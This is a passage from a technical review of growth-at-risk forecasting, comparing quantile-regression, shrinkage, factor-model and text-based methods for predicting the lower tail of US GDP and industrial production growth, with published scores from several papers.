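For the out-of-sample test, Adrian and colleagues estimated the model on data from 1973 to 1992, then added one quarter at a time through the end of 2015, repeating both steps each time. The recursive quantiles were almost identical to the full-sample ones, even for the financial crisis, which the early samples did not contain. They scored each forecast by its predicted density at the actual growth rate. The model with the NFCI often scored higher than a quantile model with current growth alone, and seldom scored lower.

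The average scores are less favourable. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024) repeated the exercise in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*, using the same data and evaluation period. The table gives their average scores for the skewed t method, where a higher log score and a lower CRPS are better.

| Predictors | Log score, one quarter | CRPS, one quarter | Log score, one year | CRPS, one year |
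|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth and NFCI | −2.24 | 1.27 | −2.02 | 0.98 |
| Current growth only | −2.31 | 1.32 | −1.99 | 0.96 |

Adding the NFCI lowers the CRPS by about 4% one quarter ahead but raises it by about 2% one year ahead, where the log score is also slightly worse. A model that beats its rival in most quarters can still have a worse average score if it fails badly in a few, and Mitchell and colleagues report that failures during the financial crisis dominate the log scores.

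The calibration results also depend on the horizon and differ between the two papers. In the original paper, the share of outcomes below each forecast quantile was within the confidence bands for the lower quantiles but outside them in the centre of the distribution. Mitchell and colleagues rejected correct calibration at the 5% level for both horizons, and all the methods they compared were better calibrated without the NFCI. Calibration in the lower tail is hard to judge in either paper, because the one-quarter test covers 92 quarters and fewer than five outcomes are expected to fall below a correct 5% quantile.

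Both comparisons use a quantile model without financial data as the benchmark, so neither separates information about the tails from information about the mean. The 4% gain at one quarter could come entirely from a better forecast of the mean.

### Crossing quantiles

Because each quantile has its own slope, the fitted lines must cross somewhere. Suppose, with current growth fixed, that the 5% quantile is −1.2 − 2.5·NFCI and the 10% quantile is −0.4 − 1.4·NFCI. In average conditions, when the NFCI is 0, they are −1.2 and −0.4. The lines cross at an NFCI of about −0.73, and in looser conditions the 5% quantile is above the 10% quantile. At an NFCI of −1, for example, the 5% quantile is 1.3 and the 10% quantile is 1.0.

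The usual fix is to sort the estimates, so that the lower number becomes the 5% quantile. Mitchell and colleagues do this before building a density. Whatever growth turns out to be, sorting lowers the combined tick loss of the two forecasts by the gap between the quantile levels times the size of the crossing. In the example the reduction is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is small compared with typical losses of 0.25 to 0.4 for these quantiles. Fitting a skewed t also removes crossings, because the quantiles of a single distribution are always in order.

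Sorting corrects the order of the estimates but does not make them more accurate. Crossings tend to occur when the slopes are badly estimated or the predictors take unusual values, and the sorted forecasts still use the same slopes.

### Few tail observations and shrinkage

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics*, apply a rule of thumb for when ordinary quantile regression becomes unreliable. The rule multiplies the sample size by τ and divides by the number of coefficients. Its proposers recommend methods designed for extreme values when the result is below about 15 to 20. For a 5% quantile with 40 years of quarterly data and three coefficients, the result is 2.7. Reaching 15 would take 900 quarters, or 225 years, of data.

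Carriero and colleagues tried one of the extreme-value methods, which adjusted some coefficients for bias but produced forecasts very similar to those of ordinary quantile regression. They then tried shrinkage, which pulls estimated slopes towards zero to reduce noise. Ridge regression adds to the tick loss a penalty that grows with the squares of the coefficients. Bayesian quantile regression starts with a prior that puts the slopes near zero and updates it with the data. A Minnesota prior shrinks the slopes on other predictors more than those on past growth. Carriero and colleagues either fixed the strength of this shrinkage in advance or estimated it. A horseshoe prior shrinks small coefficients heavily and large ones much less.

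The forecasts cover growth from 1985 to 2019 and use current growth and the NFCI as predictors. Each value in the table is a method's tick loss divided by that of ordinary quantile regression, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Horizon and quantile | Ridge | Minnesota, fixed | Minnesota, estimated | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter, 5% | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One quarter, 50% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
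| One quarter, 95% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| One year, 5% | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| One year, 50% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| One year, 95% | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Shrinkage improved the median forecasts by 2% to 9%, with all gains significant at the 5% level. At the 5% quantile, where the sample is thinnest and shrinkage ought to help most, it improved forecasts by at most 2% and in some cases worsened them by 10% or more. One explanation is that the NFCI slope really is steeper in the lower tail, so pulling it towards zero removes signal there but removes mostly noise at the median.

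All these methods shrink the slopes towards zero. Shrinking each quantile's slope towards the slope for the mean would better test whether the tails have information of their own, because the estimates would then depart from a location shift only where the data supported it. Mitchell and colleagues tried something partly similar by giving all quantiles at or below 5% a common slope, and likewise all those at or above 95%, but forecast accuracy did not improve.

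Carriero and colleagues recorded much larger gains after adding predictors. They used partial quantile regression with 29 predictors, including current growth. This method condenses all the predictors except current growth into a single factor chosen for the quantile being forecast. Compared with ordinary quantile regression on growth and the NFCI, it lowered the tick loss of the 5% forecast by 26% one quarter ahead (significant at the 5% level) and by 30% one year ahead (significant at the 10% level). Ridge regression with the same 29 predictors was 3% worse than that benchmark at one quarter and 13% worse at one year, so the extra data did not help every estimator. The gains may reflect a better forecast of the mean, because the method and the data changed together and no mean-based forecast used the same predictors.

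### The imposed density

The skewed t can have only one peak. Mitchell and colleagues build a density without that restriction from the same kind of quantile regressions. They estimate 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points, and sort them. They assume all growth rates between neighbouring quantiles are equally likely. For example, if the 20% quantile is 0.5 and the 25% quantile is 1.0, they spread a probability of 5% evenly between those two values. They attach normal tails below the 5% quantile and above the 95% quantile, each passing through the two outermost estimates on its side.

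In simulations, both methods fitted single-peaked distributions about equally well. When the true distribution had two peaks and the sample had 100 observations, the average distance between the fitted and true densities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit) was 0.30 for the skewed t and 0.03 for the new method. With 1,000 observations, the divergence was close to zero for the new method but still 0.31 for the skewed t, which can have only one peak.

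The gain on actual GDP data was much smaller. With growth and the NFCI as predictors, the new density improved the CRPS by 1% at both horizons but worsened the log score by 0.23 one quarter ahead and by 0.03 one year ahead. Combining the new density with a Minnesota prior improved the CRPS by 2% and the log score by 0.01 at both horizons, and it also improved calibration. None of the differences in average scores between methods was statistically significant.

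The new densities look very different from the skewed t in some recessions. For 2008 they have several peaks, while the skewed t has one peak and a long left tail. A formal test rejected a single peak much more often when the NFCI was among the predictors, especially in recessions. The peaks were less pronounced in out-of-sample forecasts. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone had found a similar pattern with kernel methods in 2021. Their theoretical explanation was that financial constraints that bind only some of the time can produce more than one likely outcome for the economy.

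Small samples can also create false peaks. When Mitchell and colleagues drew normal data and estimated 19 quantiles, the test wrongly rejected a single peak in 12% of samples of 50 observations and in no samples of 250. But those simulations had no predictors, whereas the density for late 2008 depends on the few quarters with comparably tight financial conditions. It may therefore have a false peak even if the full sample is large.

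Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a long left tail may be a sign of missing predictors. If the NFCI is a weak predictor, it may lower the bottom quantiles in a recession but leave the centre of the distribution too high. Better predictors would lower the centre as well. When Mitchell and colleagues added the global and financial factors that Plagborg-Møller and colleagues proposed, the forecasts became more accurate and the recession densities more symmetric, although some multiple peaks remained. In that case, part of the apparent tail risk was an error in the forecast of the centre.

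The choice of density has little effect on growth-at-risk. The two methods give expected shortfalls that follow each other closely over time, and both show a volatile left tail and a stable right one. Their estimates of skewness and tail fatness differ much more, and the new method shows less negative skewness during the financial crisis. Estimates of these higher moments also depend on the code. Adrian and colleagues' code evaluates the skewed t only for growth rates between −15% and 10%, and Mitchell and colleagues obtained far more extreme values when they removed that limit.

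### A tail that changes with conditions

*Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* addresses a limitation of linear quantile regression, which implies the same tail exponent in every state of the economy. In a tail with exponent ν(x), extreme quantiles grow in proportion to τ^(−1/ν(x)) as τ approaches zero. Linear quantile regression uses the same coefficients β(τ) in every state, so the quantiles must grow at the same rate in calm quarters and in a crisis. Far enough into the tail, the expected shortfall then becomes a fixed multiple, ν/(ν − 1), of the quantile. With ν = 5, it is 1.25 times the quantile in every state, so it adds no information about how risk is changing.

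The proposed alternative estimates the tail separately, using only observations beyond a cutoff. The exponent depends on the predictors through ν(x) = exp(x′β), and a kernel estimator gives the probability p(x) that growth falls below the cutoff c. With m for median growth, the low quantile is

Q(τ|x) = m + (c − m)·(τ/p(x))^(−1/ν(x))

Suppose the median is 3 and the cutoff is −1.5. If growth has a 10% chance of falling below the cutoff and ν is 4, the 5% quantile is −2.4. If that chance rises to 30%, the quantile falls to −4.0. If ν also drops to 2, the quantile falls to −8.0. A lower mean alone could cause the first fall in the quantile, but the second requires a heavier tail.

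In simulations with 250 or 500 observations, the standard method's estimates of the 5% quantile one quarter ahead were so biased that the true value fell outside the middle half of them. The new method's estimates were close to the true value on average. One year ahead, the standard method's estimates of expected shortfall had about twice the downward bias of the new method's. The main simulations assumed that the exponent varies as the new method specifies, but the new method also did better when the exponent was constant.

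The paper then forecast US growth one year ahead for 488 quarters, from 1895 to 2016, using current growth and a financial stress index built from newspapers. About 49 outcomes should have fallen outside the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles; 27 did with the standard method and 48 with the new one. The standard ranges were too wide after 1945, when growth became steadier, while the new ones narrowed. For a year that starts with median growth and financial conditions, the 5% quantile is −2.6 with the standard method and −1.4 with the new one.

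This is the largest improvement in coverage among these repairs, but the historical comparison measures only coverage. A range that is wider before 1945 and narrower afterwards can have the right number of breaches without predicting which years will be bad. The same caution applies to conformal prediction, which does not model the tail at all. Neither result shows an improvement over a mean forecast whose error band also changes over time.

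## Factors drawn from many predictors

The Chicago Fed weights the series in the NFCI to capture how they move together, without using GDP growth. An index built to predict growth might weight the same series quite differently. The best weights for predicting the 5% quantile might also differ from those for predicting the mean.

An example adapted from Chavez-Lopez and Lee illustrates the second possibility. Suppose two unobserved factors, f₁ and f₂, drive growth:

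Y = 1 + f₁ + (0.5f₁ + f₂)·ξ

Here ξ is standard normal, and the term in brackets is the spread, which is always positive. Mean growth is 1 + f₁, so f₂ does not help forecast the mean. The 5% quantile is 1 + 0.18f₁ − 1.645f₂, so a change in f₂ moves it about nine times as much as an equal change in f₁. A forecaster who kept only f₁ would therefore miss most of the movement in the 5% quantile.

But the shape of the distribution never changes in this example. A mean forecast whose error band widened with f₁ and f₂ would give the same 5% quantile. A factor built for the tail can therefore forecast the tail better than a factor built for the mean, even if it contains no information beyond the mean and spread.

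### Principal components ignore the target

Principal components analysis replaces many standardised series with a few weighted sums. The first component is the sum with the largest variance among those whose squared weights add up to one. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier components. The NFCI comes from a slightly different model, but *Targeted Financial Conditions Indices and Growth-at-Risk* (Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the NFCI and the first principal component of its underlying series.

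The order of the components depends on which series are in the data set. If 80 of 100 series measure leverage and 20 measure the supply of credit, the first component will mostly follow leverage, even if only the supply of credit helps predict slumps. The global and financial factors of Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also summarise co-movement among predictors.

Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, describe the problem with a factor model. Each predictor i at date t is

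xᵢₜ = φᵢfₜ + ψᵢgₜ + εᵢₜ

where f drives the chosen quantile of growth, g moves the predictors but not that quantile, and ε is noise specific to one series. For example, g could be stress in financial markets that never reaches the rest of the economy, or that the government contains in time. Averaging over many series removes ε but not g, because g affects them all.

Principal components quantile regression extracts the first K principal components of the predictors and uses them in an ordinary quantile regression. Giglio and colleagues prove that its forecasts converge to the true quantile as the numbers of predictors and periods both grow, but only if K is large enough to cover the irrelevant factors g as well as the relevant factor f. With K that large, the forecaster must estimate slopes for g from few tail observations, but a smaller K may leave out f.

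### Partial quantile regression

Partial quantile regression, the second method of Giglio and colleagues, uses growth to choose the weights. For a given quantile τ, it has three steps:

1. For each predictor separately, run a quantile regression of future growth on that predictor and keep the slope γᵢ.
2. At each date, combine the predictors into one index, weighting each by its slope: f̂ₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ γᵢxᵢₜ.
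3. Run a quantile regression of future growth on the index.

Suppose three indicators have slopes of −2, −1 and 0 at the 5% quantile, and their values this quarter are 1, 1 and 4. The index is (−2 − 1 + 0)/3 = −1. The third indicator is extremely high and would dominate a simple average, but it has no effect on the index because it has not helped to predict the lower tail.

The method produces only one index for each quantile. One index would be enough if its weights were right, because a linear quantile depends on a single combination of the factors, such as f₁ + f₂. But the slopes from the first step reflect how much each factor varies as well as how much it affects the quantile. If f₁ has four times the variance of f₂, the index is roughly 4f₁ + f₂. Chavez-Lopez and Lee note that a single factor gives consistent forecasts only when the relevant factors, and their loadings, all have the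 same variance. Otherwise, the forecast needs a second factor to correct the weights.

For the mean, Kelly and Pruitt had already solved this with their three-pass regression filter, which reverses the first step. It regresses each predictor on growth, and then on growth together with the part of growth that the first factor did not explain. Reversing the regression is valid for least squares because the slope of y on x is zero exactly when the slope of x on y is zero. Quantile regression lacks this symmetry. A 5% quantile regression of a credit spread on growth estimates the 5% quantile of the credit spread, not of growth. Growth therefore has to stay on the left-hand side of the equation, which can hold only one target.

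### Several factors from quantile covariance

Chavez-Lopez and Lee get round this by replacing growth with a variable that equals one when growth is above its historical τ-quantile and zero when it is not. The covariance between this indicator and a predictor is called the quantile covariance. It is zero exactly when the predictor's own quantile slope is zero. Since it is also an ordinary covariance, least squares works in both directions. Their quantile-covariance three-pass regression filter proceeds as follows:

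1. Create the indicator for growth above its historical τ-quantile.
2. Regress each predictor on the indicator over time, by least squares, and keep the slope.
3. At each date, regress the values of all the predictors on their slopes. The coefficient is the value of the factor at that date.
4. Run a quantile regression of growth on the factor. Create a second indicator for growth above this fitted quantile, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with both indicators to obtain two factors.
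5. Continue until there are K factors, then run a final quantile regression of growth on all of them.

Each new indicator marks the breaches that the existing factors did not predict, so the next factor captures them. To choose K, Chavez-Lopez and Lee forecast the last 30% of the sample with different numbers of factors and keep the number with the lowest tick loss.

The indicator discards the size of each fall in growth. With 160 quarters of data, the first indicator for the 5% quantile has eight zeros and 152 ones, and every slope in step 2 depends on a predictor's average over those eight quarters. The indicators also respond to factors that affect only other quantiles, so the filter has to estimate those factors too.

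Chavez-Lopez and Lee simulated 200 predictors over 200 periods, with three relevant factors and four irrelevant ones. When the noise in the predictors was independent, the out-of-sample R² at the 10% quantile was 50% for the filter with three factors, 51% for seven principal components and 41% for partial quantile regression. When the noise was strongly correlated across series and over time, the R² was 45% for the filter, 19% for principal components and 35% for partial quantile regression. Correlated noise resembles an additional common factor, so it displaces relevant factors from the first seven components. Such noise is likely in financial data, where many series are variants of the same interest-rate spread.

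The theory also implies that the forecasts are approximately normal around the true quantile in large samples. But they were clearly biased in a simulation with three factors, 100 predictors and 200 periods, which is about the size of a US growth-at-risk study. The normal approximation became acceptable only with 2,500 predictors and 5,000 periods.

Quantile factor models, which Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo introduced in 2021, estimate factors that drive the quantiles of the predictors themselves. Such a factor might worsen the worst outcomes in many credit markets at the same time without changing the average outcome. Eguren-Martin and colleagues point out that these models capture common movement within the panel, whereas a targeted index has to track a quantile of growth. A quantile factor, like a principal component, may therefore be unrelated to growth.

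### Systemic risk measures and industrial production

Giglio and colleagues tested 19 measures of systemic risk, such as bank leverage, credit spreads and the volatility of financial companies' shares. Their main target was industrial production, not GDP. They first removed the part of monthly production growth that its own past could predict, then added up the remaining shocks over each quarter. The US data run from 1946 to 2011, with out-of-sample forecasts from 1950. The benchmark was the historical quantile of the shocks. They focused on the 20% quantile because more extreme quantiles leave too few observations. Results at the 10% quantile were similar.

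Many measures predicted the 20% quantile in sample, but few did so out of sample. Only financial-sector volatility and CatFin, a value-at-risk measure computed across financial firms, were significant for the US, the UK and the euro area at every starting date. The volatility of non-financial companies' shares had little or no predictive power. A quantile regression on all the measures fit best in sample but forecast extremely badly. Partial quantile regression on the same measures forecast significantly better than the historical quantile in a wide range of specifications.

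The risk measures predicted the median much less well than the lower quantiles. In almost every case, the slope was significantly steeper at the 20% quantile than at the median, which is evidence against a pure location shift but consistent with a location-scale model. First removing the predictable part of production helps isolate the effect of financial stress, and adding principal components of macroeconomic data to that step made little difference. But Giglio and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with a mean forecast based on the risk measures.

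Hindsight may also make the results look too good, because economists proposed many of these measures after the 2008 crisis, when they already knew that the measures had risen sharply during it. The results could also be biased in the opposite direction, because the Federal Reserve tends to cut interest rates when systemic risk rises, which may prevent some of the slumps the measures would otherwise have predicted.

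### The three-pass filter on GDP and production

In the January 2025 version of their paper, Chavez-Lopez and Lee applied the filter to real GDP growth, using 16 of the same risk measures and current growth as predictors. The data run from 1971 to 2011, and the target is annual growth one quarter ahead. The table gives the out-of-sample R² at the 5% quantile relative to the historical quantile. The rolling estimation window is 40 quarters for forecasts starting in 1981, 80 for those starting in 1991 and 120 for those starting in 2001.

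| Method | From 1981 | From 1991 | From 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 measures, no factor | −112% | 46% | 49% |
| First principal component | 15% | 47% | 12% |
| Partial quantile regression | 19% | 55% | 59% |
| Three-pass filter, one factor | 21% | 58% | 59% |
| Three-pass filter, one factor, monthly predictors | 55% | 65% | 61% |

The −112% comes from estimating 18 coefficients on 40 observations. With 120 observations the problem disappears, and at the 10% and 25% quantiles the regression on all 16 measures did better than either one-factor method with quarterly predictors. With the shortest window, switching to monthly predictors improved the forecasts far more than switching from partial quantile regression to the filter.

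The high R² values are weak evidence about tail risk. Annual growth one quarter ahead covers four quarters, three of which are already over at the time of the forecast, so any model that includes current growth would easily beat a constant historical quantile. Chavez-Lopez and Lee included neither a model with current growth alone nor a mean-based benchmark. The evaluation from 2001 also contains only 44 quarters.

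The October 2025 version uses the component series of the NFCI to forecast industrial production, a monthly substitute for GDP, from June 2007 to December 2023. Chavez-Lopez and Lee again measured R² against the historical quantile, with no mean-based benchmark. The table covers forecasts for August 2011 onwards.

| Method | 3 months, 5% | 3 months, median | 12 months, 5% | 12 months, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
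| NFCI | 16% | −5% | 25% | −3% |
| Three principal components | 21% | −11% | 38% | 8% |
| Partial quantile regression | 20% | 0% | 36% | 5% |
| Three-pass filter, three factors | 27% | 9% | 38% | 22% |

Every method appears to do much better in the lower tail than at the median. The evaluation's starting date probably explains part of this. The first forecasts used about 50 months of data, which included the Great Recession, so the historical 5% quantile was very low. Any model whose forecasts reflected the calmer conditions after 2011 could beat it. When the evaluation starts in October 2015, the R² of the NFCI at 12 months drops from 25% to 8%, and three principal components do slightly better than the three-factor filter (22% against 20%).

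Twelve months ahead, the three-factor filter and three principal components forecast the 5% quantile about equally well. The filter does much better at the 10% quantile (46% against 33%), the 25% quantile (26% against 8%) and the median (22% against 8%), so its advantage is not specific to the lower tail.

### Targeted financial conditions indices

Eguren-Martin and colleagues start from principal components and then choose a combination of them for each quantile and horizon. They standardise the series in the NFCI, extract the components and keep the first r. They then rotate these components, which means replacing them with new combinations that are still uncorrelated and still have unit variance. With two components, the first rotated factor is

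f̃ = cos(θ)·f₁ + sin(θ)·f₂

An angle of 0° gives the first component, 90° gives the second, and other angles mix them. A numerical search finds the angle at which a quantile regression of growth on f̃ and lagged growth has the lowest tick loss. With r components there are r − 1 angles. Eguren-Martin and colleagues choose r by fit, with a penalty for extra parameters, and cap it at 15% of the number of available series.

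The rotated factor gives the same fitted quantile as a quantile regression on all r components, because any weighted sum of the components is a rotated factor multiplied by a slope. The rotation is therefore less novel than it looks, and the method is principal components quantile regression with r chosen from the data, presented as a single index. Readers can use the index to see which financial series move with each quantile of growth.

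The models forecast US GDP growth one quarter and one year ahead, and all of them include lagged growth. The evaluation period runs from 1999 to 2019. Eguren-Martin and colleagues rebuilt their indices at each date from the financial series then available, but used the 2019 vintage of GDP throughout. The table divides each competing model's quantile-weighted score by that of the targeted index, so 1.18 means the competing model's average loss was 18% higher.

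| Horizon and region | NFCI | First principal component | Partial quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter, left tail | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| One quarter, centre | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| One year, left tail | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| One year, centre | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.31 |
| One year, right tail | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.22 |

Most of the differences are significant at the 10% level. The gains over the NFCI are small at one quarter and substantial at one year, even though the NFCI forecasts had the advantage of a revised index. At one year the gain is larger in the left tail than in the centre, but the centre also improves considerably. All the rivals are quantile regressions, so the scores cannot be used to measure how much of the left-tail gain would remain against a mean forecast that used the same components. The left-tail score also gives considerable weight to quantiles near the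 median, and the sample has only 84 quarters.

Partial quantile regression did worse here than the plain NFCI, by about 14% in the left tail at one quarter and 19% at one year. Carriero and colleagues found large gains over the NFCI with the same method. The results may differ because of the number of predictors. Carriero and colleagues used 29 and Giglio and colleagues used 19, while the NFCI has more than 100. With so many series, some will have steep estimated slopes in the lower tail by chance, and partial quantile regression gives those series large weights. Eguren-Martin and colleagues suggest that discarding the minor components first removes much of this noise.

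The share of a series' variance that an index explains measures how much that series matters to the index. Compared with the first principal component, the one-year index for the 5% quantile follows credit and risk indicators more closely and leverage indicators less closely. The index for the median explains more of the variance of several leverage indicators and less of that of several credit indicators. The most important individual series are similar for the 5% index and the principal component, and include surveys of how easily consumers and small firms can borrow, the slope of the Treasury yield curve and the spreads on interbank deposits.

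These shares measure how closely a series moves with an index, not how much it improves the forecast. The subindices of the NFCI allow a more direct comparison, though for industrial production rather than GDP. In the tests by Chavez-Lopez and Lee from 2011 onwards, the R² at the 5% quantile 12 months ahead was 34% for non-financial leverage, the best subindex, 31% for credit, 27% for leverage and 17% for risk. The result for credit agrees with the targeted index, but the results for risk and leverage do not.

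### Factors against a mean forecast with a changing spread

Manzan, in *Forecasting the distribution of economic variables in a data-rich environment*, included mean-based forecasts in the comparison. The targets relevant here are US industrial production and employment, again not GDP, at horizons of three, six and twelve months. Manzan made 438 monthly forecasts from 1975 to 2011, drawing on 143 macroeconomic series. The benchmark is an autoregression with stochastic volatility, in which past growth predicts the mean and the variance of the normal errors drifts over time:

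Yₜ₊ₕ = α + Σᵢ βᵢYₜ₋ᵢ₊₁ + σₜ₊ₕεₜ₊ₕ,  ln σ²ₜ₊ₕ = μ + φ ln σ²ₜ + ηₜ₊ₕ

Manzan compared this with a quantile autoregression, which uses only past growth, and with two extensions of it that add the macroeconomic data. One adds three or five principal components. The other uses LASSO, which adds to the tick loss a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. A further model adds five principal components to the mean equation of the mean-based benchmark, so the macroeconomic data can move the mean but not the spread or the shape.

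The table gives t-statistics for the difference in tick loss between each model and the benchmark, for forecasts six months ahead. A negative value means the model had a lower loss than the benchmark, and values below −1.645 are significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

| Target and model | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production: quantile autoregression | −1.63 | −0.93 | 0.52 |
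| Production: with five components | −2.40 | −1.06 | −0.87 |
| Production: with LASSO | −2.71 | −1.70 | −0.78 |
| Production: mean-based, five components in the mean | −2.14 | −1.30 | −0.44 |
| Employment: quantile autoregression | −1.69 | −2.01 | 2.40 |
| Employment: with five components | −2.51 | −1.97 | 0.26 |
| Employment: with LASSO | −2.51 | −1.72 | 1.03 |
| Employment: mean-based, five components in the mean | −3.41 | −1.58 | −1.03 |

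Manzan concludes that macroeconomic indicators are most useful in the tails, perhaps because they anticipate changes in uncertainty that the stochastic volatility model misses. The results for the mean-based model with components cast doubt on that explanation. Its components affect only the mean, yet its gains are also significant at the 5% quantile and insignificant at the median. A better mean forecast can evidently produce this pattern by itself, perhaps because the largest errors in the mean occur in recessions, when tick loss for a low quantile penalises them most heavily.

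The t-statistics do not measure the size of the gains, and Manzan does not test the quantile models directly against the mean-based model with components. At the 5% quantile, LASSO has the strongest result for production and the mean-based model has the strongest for employment. Twelve months ahead, even the quantile autoregression beats the benchmark for production at the 5% quantile (t = −2.49), so at that horizon some of the apparent gain from macroeconomic data comes from a weak benchmark.

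LASSO selects predictors separately at each quantile. For production and employment, it often selected producer prices, the gap between the three-month Treasury bill rate and the federal funds rate, and the new orders index from a survey of purchasing managers. For employment, it also often selected housing permits. Some choices depended on the quantile. For example, savings deposits helped predict employment only at the top quantiles.

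The forecasts made with data to December 2007, the month the recession began, show the difference between moving the mean and moving the tail. The quantile autoregression's median forecast for production growth was still positive. LASSO, estimated on all past data, lowered the median almost to zero and also lowered the top quantiles, much as a location shift would. The model with principal components, estimated on a 15-year rolling window, left the median nearly unchanged but lowered the 5% quantile. Production then fell much further than any of the models had predicted, especially in the second half of 2008.

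## Shrinkage, trees, combinations and text

Factor methods compress many predictors into a few series before the quantile regression. A forecaster can also keep every predictor but shrink their coefficients, replace the linear model with regression trees, or combine several models' forecasts. Economists have also looked for new predictors in text, such as central bank minutes and company reports.

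### Why a large regression needs a penalty

*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) forecasts average US growth over the next four quarters with 123 series from FRED-MD, a public database of monthly macroeconomic and financial data. Adding a constant and current growth gives the regression 125 coefficients. The data begin in 1973, so the first forecast, made from the end of 2007, can use only about 136 completed four-quarter outcomes. Without a penalty, the fitted 5% quantile would normally pass exactly through 125 of these 136 observations, with at most six below it, and would fit the past almost perfectly but forecast very poorly.

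A large-sample approximation shows how the cost grows. With normal errors, estimating k coefficients from n independent observations raises expected tick loss by a fraction of about

k·τ(1 − τ) / (2n·φ²)

where φ is the standard normal density at the quantile. For three coefficients and 200 quarters, the increase is 1.2% at the median and 3.3% at the 5% quantile. For 125 coefficients it is about 50% and 140%, and the approximation is too kind to a model that large. Each extra coefficient costs nearly three times as much at the 5% quantile as at the median.

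Penalised quantile regression adds a penalty to the tick loss, based on squared coefficients for ridge and absolute ones for LASSO:

min Σₜ ρ_τ(yₜ₊ₕ − c − xₜ′β) + λ·penalty(β)

Suppose a least-squares regression has uncorrelated, standardised predictors and unpenalised coefficients of −2, −0.5 and 0.1. A ridge penalty that halves the first coefficient also halves the others, giving −1, −0.25 and 0.05. A LASSO penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.4, the coefficients become −1.6, −0.1 and 0, so the third predictor drops out.

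Macroeconomic predictors are highly correlated, which makes LASSO's selection of variables unstable. If two almost identical credit spreads have a combined coefficient of −1, the ridge penalty favors giving each −0.5, because 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1². The LASSO penalty is the same for every split, so LASSO tends to keep whichever spread fits slightly better, and a few new quarters of data can reverse the choice. Ortiz and Rodrigo use ridge because earlier research on macroeconomic forecasting found that many related series each contain a little predictive information.

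The forecaster must also choose λ. Ortiz and Rodrigo tried different values on 92 earlier outcomes, ending in 2007, and kept the strongest penalty whose loss was statistically indistinguishable from the best. They did this separately for three groups of quantiles and chose 0.56 for the lower ones (5% to 25%), 100 for the central ones (30% to 70%) and 100 for the upper ones (75% to 95%). A penalty of 100 leaves the 123 series with almost no influence, so above the 25% quantile the large model is nearly the same as a regression without them.

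### Selecting predictors for the 5% quantile

Adrian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning Growth at Risk*, select a few predictors instead of shrinking them all. Their method, quantile partial correlation regression, builds the model one predictor at a time:

1. Fit the 5% quantile with the predictors chosen so far, and record when growth fell below it.
2. For each remaining predictor, remove the part that the chosen predictors, and others closely correlated with them, can explain.
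3. Add the predictor whose remaining part is most strongly correlated with the breaches.
4. Repeat, then keep the number of predictors that minimises an information criterion, which rewards fit and charges for size.

Step 2 reduces the risk of choosing several versions of the same credit spread. In theory, given enough data, the method finds all the relevant predictors, even when there are more candidates than observations and the data are time series. Adrian and colleagues compare it with penalised quantile regressions, which lack such a guarantee for time series. These include LASSO and two variants, SCAD and MCP, which penalise large coefficients less than LASSO does.

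The main target is monthly industrial production, because selection methods performed poorly in the tails of short samples in simulations. Production growth has a correlation of 0.75 with GDP growth in their data, and they report qualitatively similar results for quarterly GDP. Financial indicators remained important for the 5% quantile when the method could also select from a broad set of other predictors. Labour-market variables, housing variables and capacity utilisation also mattered, and each group's importance changed over time.

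The fitted quantile is a weighted sum of the selected predictors, so it can be split by sector. The terms for credit spreads and interest rates add up to a financial index, those for employment to a labour-market index, and so on. Each index measures how far its sector moves the 5% quantile when the other sectors' predictors are held fixed. The financial, labour and housing indices follow standard measures of their own sectors and are at most weakly correlated with measures of the other sectors. The NFCI, by contrast, is significantly correlated with labour-market and housing measures, so part of its steep slope in the lower tail may reflect a weak economy rather than financial stress.

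Adrian and colleagues describe their method's forecasts as competitive with those of other machine-learning methods and volatility models, including GARCH. GARCH uses only past growth, so matching its accuracy would be weak evidence that a large set of predictors adds information about the tails. The paper's stronger result is about which variables accompany a low 5% quantile.

### Disagreement at the Federal Reserve

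Ortiz and Rodrigo tested whether discussions at the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, help to forecast the distribution of growth. Their main signal is the Hidden Dissent index, which uses the minutes to estimate how much disagreement in the discussion did not appear in the vote. The index comes from a deep-learning model that Tsang and Yang trained to recognise the language of members who formally vote against a decision. The FOMC publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting, and for each forecast Ortiz and Rodrigo use only minutes of meetings held in the previous quarter.

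They start with current growth, then add the NFCI, the 123 series, or both. The two regressions without the 123 series have no penalty. In the others, the penalty applies only to the 123 series, not to current growth, the NFCI or the dissent index. They score 19 quantiles of four-quarter growth for 70 overlapping periods ending between late 2008 and early 2026. The table gives average tick loss; the values for the two models with dissent are calculated from the reported percentage gains.

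| Predictors | Lower quantiles | Central quantiles | Upper quantiles | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.542 | 0.630 |
| Growth, NFCI | 0.467 | 0.761 | 0.557 | 0.630 |
| Growth, 123 series | 0.508 | 0.732 | 0.541 | 0.623 |
| Growth, 123 series, NFCI | 0.426 | 0.760 | 0.556 | 0.619 |
| Growth, dissent | 0.527 | 0.692 | 0.519 | 0.603 |
| Growth, 123 series, NFCI, dissent | 0.407 | 0.697 | 0.550 | 0.582 |

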